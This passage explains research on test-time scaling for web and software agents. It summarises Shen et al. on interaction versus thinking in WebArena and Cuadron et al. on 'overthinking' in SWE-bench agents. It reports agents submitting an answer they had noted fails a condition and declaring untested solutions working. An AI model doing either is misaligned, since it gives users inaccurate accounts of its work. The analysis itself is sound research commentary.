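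In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this on websites. They ran an agent based on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on 62 WebArena tasks with up to 30 actions each. The agent completed 23.8% of the tasks when it wrote a short chain of thought before each action, and 14.8% when it wrote none.

They then compared three ways to spend more tokens:

- More interaction: when the agent declared the task finished, a prompt asked it to check again, and it could go on acting.
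- More thinking: before each action, a prompt asked the agent to wait and think again, up to four times.
- More candidates: at each step, the agent proposed three, five or seven actions, and the most common one won.

More interaction raised the success rate to at least 28%. With more thinking, the rate leveled off at about 26%. Generating more candidates used the most compute and helped least. Shen and colleagues argue that this is because each action can bring back new information, whereas "thinking for longer simply reorganizes information that the agent already has".

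The experiment is small, and a gain of just over four points is about three tasks. It also doesn't completely separate acting from thinking, because asking the agent to check again also prompts it to think, just when it is about to stop too early. In one case, the agent found the right address in an address book and declared success, then realised when it checked that the task was to change the address. After a first check, the agent changed its action about 25% of the time, compared with 15% when asked to think longer before an action. Too many checks could also make it abandon a right answer, and its score on map tasks fell.

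To get past the limits of prompting, Shen and colleagues trained the agent. It attempted many tasks, and they trained it further on the attempts that a larger Gemma model judged successful. What they varied was the maximum number of actions per attempt. These are the results on WebVoyager, a set of 427 tasks on live websites, and on the whole of WebArena:

| | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
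| No extra training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| At most 10 actions throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| At most 30 actions throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit raised from 10 to 30 during training | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Allowing more actions from the start worsened the agent's results on the live sites. The training rewards every action in a successful attempt, including pointless ones, and in long attempts the agent learned to associate random clicks with success. When the limit started low and then rose, the agent learned first to complete simple tasks and then to explore.

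One task was to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. The trained agent opened a recipe but couldn't close a pop-up. It tried another, which gave no temperature, then went back to the list and found one that met all the conditions. Earlier in training, it had kept returning to the first recipe. The trained agent backtracks without a search program and within a single attempt, so it keeps what it has learned. But nothing resets the website, so it can't undo a purchase.

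As the agent's attempts grew longer, its reasoning before each action became shorter. Shen and colleagues see this as a useful trade-off, though the reasoning may have become too short in some cases. When asked for a software project from 2022, the agent found one from 2021, wrote that it didn't meet the condition, and submitted it anyway. More observations would not have helped, because the agent had the right information and failed to act on it.

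### Agents that reason instead of acting

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked at the opposite failure in software work. They ran 19 models on problems from SWE-bench Verified and examined about 4,000 attempts. Each agent could read and edit files, run code and see the results. They describe three ways in which agents relied on their own predictions when they could have looked:

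- An agent keeps extending its plan and hardly does anything. Cuadron and colleagues call this analysis paralysis.
- After an error, an agent issues a whole series of actions at once, each of which assumes that the previous one worked. These are "rogue actions".
- An agent stops because it has concluded that its solution works, or that the task is impossible, without testing either. This is premature disengagement.

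In the empty-file example, an agent with the second problem might rewrite stage three, change the code that depends on it and delete the old version, all before checking whether stage three was at fault.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each attempt and scored this behaviour from 0 to 10, without being told whether the attempt had succeeded. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. (The text calls this "nearly three times higher", but 3.5 is about 1.6 times 2.2.) Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among the others.

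This doesn't prove that overthinking causes failure. An agent that can't understand the code may fail for that reason, and may also keep planning instead of acting because its actions keep going wrong. Smaller models overthought more and solved fewer tasks, which also fits this explanation. In addition, a single language model assigned the overthinking scores, and Cuadron and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings on only 20 attempts.

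Another result is more useful because it comes from a single model, so differences between models can't explain it. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the problems for $1,400. With low effort, it solved 21.0% for $400. Running the low-effort version twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score gave 27.3% for $800, and running it three times gave 30.3% for $1,200. This is parallel reasoning with a new selection rule. The score evidently helps identify the better attempts, whether or not overthinking caused the others to fail.

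Reasoning at length is not the problem in itself, because a model can do so and still look at the results of its actions, which is what the overthinking score measures. The low-effort version of o1 scored slightly higher than the high-effort version, 2.8 compared with 2.4. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model.

### Reasoning between tool calls

Agents built on reasoning models generally use the same loop as ReAct, with longer thoughts. OpenHands, the software that Cuadron and colleagues used, adds every action and response to a running record, and the model reads the task and this record before choosing the next action.

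How a model calls its tools can matter a lot. Some models write commands as ordinary text, following instructions in the prompt. Others have native function calling, a fixed format for requesting tools that their developers built in. When Cuadron and colleagues switched o1 to native function calling, it solved 47.7% of the problems instead of 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. That gain is much larger than any selection method gave, but part of it may come from fewer badly written commands or other differences between the two set-ups. On a separate test of tool use over several turns, native function calling raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, and Cuadron and colleagues conclude that function calling can't explain all of the earlier gain.

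Neither they nor Shen and colleagues directly compared an agent that plans everything first with one that revises its plan after each result. Their evidence for alternating between planning and acting is indirect. For the same number of tokens, a web agent gained more from extra interaction than from longer thoughts, and software agents that acted on untested predictions tended to fail. The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of these effects may differ now.

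The case for alternating is also weaker when the agent can predict the results. If it needs to read three files, it loses nothing by requesting them all at once, because the content of one doesn't affect whether it can read the others. But when it has to find a fault, repair it and build on the repair, each step depends on the result of the last. An agent that planned all three steps in advance would have to guess the fault, and in the five-stage example it would guess wrong four times out of five.
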